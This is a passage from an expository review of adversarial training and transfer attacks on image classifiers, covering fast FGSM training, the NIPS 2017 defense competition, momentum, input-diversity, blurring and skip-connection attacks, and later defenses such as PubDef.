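Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got a very similar method to work. They chose the random starting point uniformly from the whole budget, took a larger gradient step (1.25ε in most experiments), and cut off any change beyond ε. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, their model had 46% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 12 minutes of training. Plain FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy. Training on seven-step PGD with the same speedups gave 51% but took 69 minutes.

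They also repeated the MNIST experiment with ten random seeds. Training on R+FGSM gave an average accuracy of 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so the 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues reported was one result from a very wide range. A uniform starting point raised the average to 73%, and adding a full-sized step raised it to 86%, with a standard deviation below one point.

Wong and colleagues, who coined the term catastrophic overfitting, partly rescued failing versions of FGSM training by stopping early, when accuracy against a short PGD attack on a few training images dropped. Plain FGSM training then reached 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 0%.

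They thought a random start helps because it makes the pixel changes more varied. Training on R+FGSM with two equal steps changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the model never trains on the values in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after setting every pixel change to −ε or +ε. Accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so the values in between are not necessary.

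They argue that a random start helps because it makes the total perturbation smaller on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. They showed that FGSM with no randomness and a step of 7 instead of 8 worked as well as the method of Wong and colleagues when both used early stopping. On CIFAR-10, a random start only extended the range in which training worked from ε = 6 to ε = 9, and accuracy was 0% at ε = 10.

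Researchers have since proposed many other remedies. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared over twenty fast training methods on the same networks, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The best single-step methods reached about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 50.5% of the best multi-step method, in roughly 40% of the training time. The method of Wong and colleagues averaged 43%, with a standard deviation of 5 points over three runs. Good results on one dataset did not guarantee the same on another. NuAT, the top single-step method on CIFAR-10, reached only 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the best multi-step method reached 27%.

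*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes another competing explanation for the collapse, in which the model loses features it had learned to share between classes.

Pan proposes resetting the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on validation images drops by more than 8 points. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's training method collapsed. With resets, none of four did, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.5%. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. Resetting doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average collapses along with the weights. It also depends on detecting the collapse, and in one run accuracy on the validation images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared.

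## Tests by independent attackers, 2017 to 2026

Tramèr and colleagues chose both the defense and the attacks in their own experiments. Outside attackers first tested the defense on a large scale in a competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results. Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the organizers, had also helped develop the defense.

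### The NIPS 2017 competition

Teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs. The organizers ran every attack on the same images, then ran every defense on all the resulting adversarial images. The attacks couldn't query the defenses. Non-targeted attacks tried to cause any wrong label, and targeted attacks tried to cause a specified one. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, on the scale from 0 to 255. The final, in October 2017, used 5,000 secret images and had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defenses.

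A defense d scored its average accuracy over the set of attacks A and the N images:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big]$$

Here a(I<sub>k</sub>) is the k-th image after attack a, y<sub>k</sub> is its correct label, and the bracket is 1 if the defense is right and 0 otherwise. This measure counts weak attacks and small budgets as much as strong ones, so it overstates how well a defense would do against a real attacker, who would use the best attack available. The organizers therefore also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that fooled it most often.

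The images were also easy to classify. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 classified 97.9% of the unmodified development images correctly, compared with 79.8% of the ImageNet test set. It led the first development round, which was held in August and had 70 submissions, with a score of 95.3%. The runner-up scored 89.9%.

Tramèr and colleagues then released the model's weights, and most of the final submissions built on them. These are four of the final results, in percent:

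| Rank | Defense | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A network that removes adversarial noise (team TSAIL) | 95.3 | 11.8 |
| 2 | Random resizing and padding, then the released model (team iyswim) | 92.4 | 25.2 |
| 24 | Random image changes, then the released model (Rafael Moraes) | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| 56 | The released model, unmodified | 77.3 | 1.9 |

Attackers could by then compute examples on the model's actual weights, so the drop from 95.3% to 77.3% doesn't measure its resistance to transfer attacks. The winning non-targeted attack, also by TSAIL, used eight source models at once, including the released model. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives this attack's official success rates as 93.0% against the unmodified model but 43.2% against the second-placed defense, which put random resizing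 and padding in front of the same weights.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defense came fourth, measured more directly how the released model's error rate depended on the source models. With ε = 16, the released model misclassified 23.8% of examples computed on seven undefended models and 94.4% of examples computed on four adversarially trained models, one of which was the released model itself.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that defenses using their model had higher worst-case accuracy than the winner. Moraes's entry had the highest of all, but much of that accuracy must have come from its random changes to the images, since the same model without them scored 1.9%. The attackers also didn't know which changes to prepare for. If they had, they could have computed their examples on randomly changed images, which soon became a standard technique.

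### Reading the attack results

Later papers mostly report success rates, which are not directly comparable with the error rates reported by Tramèr and colleagues, because the error rates also count images misclassified without an attack. The worst transfer attack raised the error rate of the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 20.2% to 27.0%. If the images the model already misclassified stayed misclassified, the attack fooled it on another 6.8% of all images, which is a success rate of about 8.5% on the 79.8% it classified correctly without an attack.

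Dong and colleagues, also members of TSAIL, tested the released models on 1,000 images that every model in their study classified correctly. FGSM examples from four undefended source models, used one at a time, fooled the Inception ResNet v2 on 4.8% to 7.5% of the images. They fooled the Inception v3 with two static models on 11.3% to 14.6%, compared with the 13.6% that the same conversion gives. The original results therefore held up well when outsiders used the original kind of attack, and the much higher rates below come from better attacks.

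### Momentum and several source models

To keep multi-step attacks from overfitting to the source model, Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The division scales each gradient to the same total size, α is the step size, and μ sets how much of the past total to keep. They used μ = 1, which keeps all of it. Directions that recur then build up and outweigh those that appear at only one step.

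With one source model, the momentum attack fooled the defended Inception ResNet v2 at most 15.7% of the time. Dong and colleagues also attacked six models at once by averaging their class scores before converting them to probabilities, each time holding out one of the three ensemble-trained models as the target. The momentum attack fooled the two Inception v3 models 37.6% and 40.3% of the time and the Inception ResNet v2 23.3%. The plain multi-step attack fooled the same targets 18.6%, 18.7% and 9.9% of the time.

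Tramèr and colleagues had found that attacking their three holdout models together did not strengthen their attacks. Their strongest attack was FGSM, which also gained little from extra source models in tests by Dong and colleagues. Against the Inception ResNet v2, it succeeded 6.4% of the time with six source models and 7.5% with the best single one. Multi-step attacks benefited much more, probably because they can keep adjusting a perturbation until it fools all the sources.

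The six source models always included the other two ensemble-trained models. A real attacker might not have these defended models, but including them may not have helped. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) used four undefended models as sources for the momentum attack and reported higher success rates of 50.5%, 48.3% and 32.8%. The comparison is rough because the test images differed.

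### Random resizing, blurring and skip connections

Xie, Zhang and colleagues, whose defense placed second in the competition, turned its random resizing and padding into an attack. At each step, with probability one half, the attack computes the gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on the exact source model. They used ε = 15 and the same choice of six source models. Adding this input diversity to the momentum attack raised the success rates from 22.8%, 26.1% and 15.8% to 44.6%, 44.5% and 39.4%.

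They also repeated the competition's winning attack with this addition, which raised its success rate against their own random-resizing defense from 45.7% to 69.8%. The defense had evidently done well in the competition partly because attackers did not expect it.

Dong, Pang and colleagues started from a difference between models. Undefended networks tend to rely on similar regions of an image, while defended ones rely on others, so a perturbation fitted to the first group can miss what matters to the second. They looked for perturbations that work on many slightly shifted copies of an image. Computing a gradient for each copy would be expensive. However, if a small shift barely changes what the network computes, averaging over the copies is the same as blurring a single gradient:

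$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)$$

W is a 15 × 15 grid of weights, largest in the middle, and the star means sliding this grid over the gradient. This blurs the gradient, which approximates using 225 shifted copies of the image with almost no extra computation.

With the same four undefended sources, blurring raised FGSM's success rate against the defended Inception ResNet v2 from 13.4% to 31.6%, although the attack still computed only one gradient per source model. Tramèr and colleagues had trained the defended model on unblurred single-step perturbations, so it may have learned to resist their fine-grained patterns but gained little protection against smoother ones. Blurring combined with input diversity succeeded 78.0% of the time.

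Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, exploited the structure of the source model. A ResNet is a chain of blocks, each of which takes an input z and outputs z + f(z). The plain z is the skip connection, which carries the input past the block's own computation f. When an attacker computes the gradient, each block contributes a factor of 1 + f′(z). Wu and colleagues reduced the second part:

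$$1 + f'(z) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; 1 + \gamma f'(z), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

The attack by Wu and colleagues takes more of the gradient through the skip connections, which they believe carry low-level information that different networks share. With blurring added, and three undefended source models from the ResNet and DenseNet families, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time against the defended Inception ResNet v2.

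The table gives success rates in percent against the three released models. "Ens3" and "ens4" are the Inception v3 models trained with two and three static models.

| Attack | Source models | Ens3 | Ens4 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-step | Six, two of them defended | 18.6 | 18.7 | 9.9 |
| Momentum | Six, two of them defended | 37.6 | 40.3 | 23.3 |
| Momentum and input diversity (ε = 15) | Six, two of them defended | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.4 |
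| Input diversity | Four undefended | 66.0 | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| Input diversity and blurring | Four undefended | 84.8 | 82.7 | 78.0 |
| Skip connections and blurring | Three undefended | 87.7 | 85.1 | 77.8 |

The tests in these rows used different images and counted successes slightly differently. Wu and colleagues selected images that their source models classified correctly, so some of the "successes" are images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. Dong, Pang and colleagues counted every misclassification on 1,000 images from the competition. Differences of a few percentage points between papers therefore mean little, but the rise from about 10% to 78% is far too large for these details to explain.

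### The authors' amendment

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a section on later work to their paper. They wrote that the best attack so far, by Wu and colleagues, reduced the paper's most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy. An attack by Dong, Pang and colleagues had done equally well against that model a year earlier, although one of its sources was an undefended model with the target's architecture. Wu and colleagues matched this result with fewer source models, all of different architectures.

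Tramèr and colleagues also changed the abstract's claim about black-box attacks from "strong robustness" to "stronger robustness", and acknowledged there that later attacks reduced the models' accuracy. The theoretical bound had allowed for this outcome, since it is informative only when future attacks resemble those used in training.

"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" maintains that the method still improves robustness against the new attacks. The results of Wu and colleagues support this, but the remaining benefit is much smaller than it first appeared. With the same three source models, their momentum attack fooled the undefended Inception ResNet v2 76.5% of the time and the defended one 39.3%. Under the most successful attack they report against each model, the rates were 88.3% and 77.8%.

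Blurring alone succeeded more often against the defended model (66.2%) than against the undefended one (56.8%). Part of the difference may be because attacks on defended models ran for 20 steps instead of 10. Still, the result suggests that the training partly moved the model's weakness from one kind of perturbation to another.

### The released models as a yardstick

The three models remained common targets long after stronger defenses existed. A July 2025 study reported success rates of 82.5% to 90.0% against them. Their weights haven't changed since 2017, so they are useful for measuring progress in attacks. If the images, budget and source models are the same, a higher success rate means a better attack.

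These tests show little about how easily an attacker could fool a current, well-defended classifier. Attack designers have also had years to adapt to the models tested. Dong, Pang and colleagues, for example, chose the size of their blur by trying different sizes against defended models, including the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2. An attacker who couldn't query the target would have to choose without this feedback, as Wu and colleagues did when they set γ using only their source models.

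### Multi-step training on ImageNet

The amendment also says that multi-step adversarial training had superseded the results of ensemble adversarial training. Xie, Wu and colleagues had made multi-step training work on ImageNet in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) by using far more computation. They trained only on adversarial images, which they computed on the model itself using 30 steps of PGD and ε = 16. Training a ResNet-152 took about 52 hours on 128 GPUs.

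They also added blocks that smooth the network's internal features, for example by replacing the features at each location with a weighted average over all locations. Under a 10-step white-box attack, the full model had 55.7% accuracy, and the same network without these blocks had 52.5%. The training therefore did most of the work. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the earlier attempt at this scale, had reached 27.9%. After 2,000 attack steps, the model of Xie, Wu and colleagues still had 42.6% accuracy. (These attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than causing any mistake.)

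The model also won the defense track of a follow-up competition in 2018, with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. An image counted as correct only if the model classified every attacker's version of it correctly. This is much stricter than the average used in 2017, so 50.6% is more impressive than it looks beside the earlier scores of over 90%.

### A return to training on other models' attacks

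Multi-step training reduces accuracy on unmodified images, so it is unattractive to anyone mainly worried about transfer attacks. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) returned to training on adversarial examples from other models. They assume a weaker attacker than Tramèr and colleagues did, one who computes examples on publicly available models but can't train a model or send the target many queries.

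They describe the situation as a game in which the attacker picks a source model S and an attack method A. The defender trains one classifier to do well on both unmodified images and the attacker's possible choices:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L\big(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_i, y\big)\Big]$$

Each i is a pair of one source model and one attack, and π<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the attacker uses that pair. Finding the best strategies for both sides is impractical, so Sitawarin and colleagues draw one pair at random at each training step, which in most cases works as well as anything else they tried.

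The procedure closely resembles ensemble adversarial training, with two main changes. None of the adversarial examples come from the model being trained, and the defender chooses source models that were trained in different ways. The three ImageNet sources are an ordinary model, an adversarially trained one and one trained to withstand image corruption such as noise. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how the sources were trained affected the defense more than their architecture did. The static models of Tramèr and colleagues differed only in architecture, which may be one reason adding a third helped so little.

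The test used 24 public models and 11 attack methods, several of which build on the ideas above. The last column gives the percent accuracy under the most successful combination of model and attack.

| ImageNet model | Unmodified images | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 78.6 | 63.0 |

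PubDef does much better than ordinary adversarial training in both columns and loses under two points on unmodified images. But the comparison favors PubDef, because the adversarially trained model was also built to withstand white-box attacks. PubDef's protection depends on the attacker not having its weights, and the 2017 competition showed how quickly such protection can disappear once the weights are public.

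The choice of source model also matters to attackers. Tramèr and colleagues had found that examples computed on their models trained with single-step attacks were weak even against undefended networks, but research from December 2025 found that adversarially trained models are better sources for attacks. Both findings can hold if the earlier weakness came from gradient masking, which adversarial training does not always cause.
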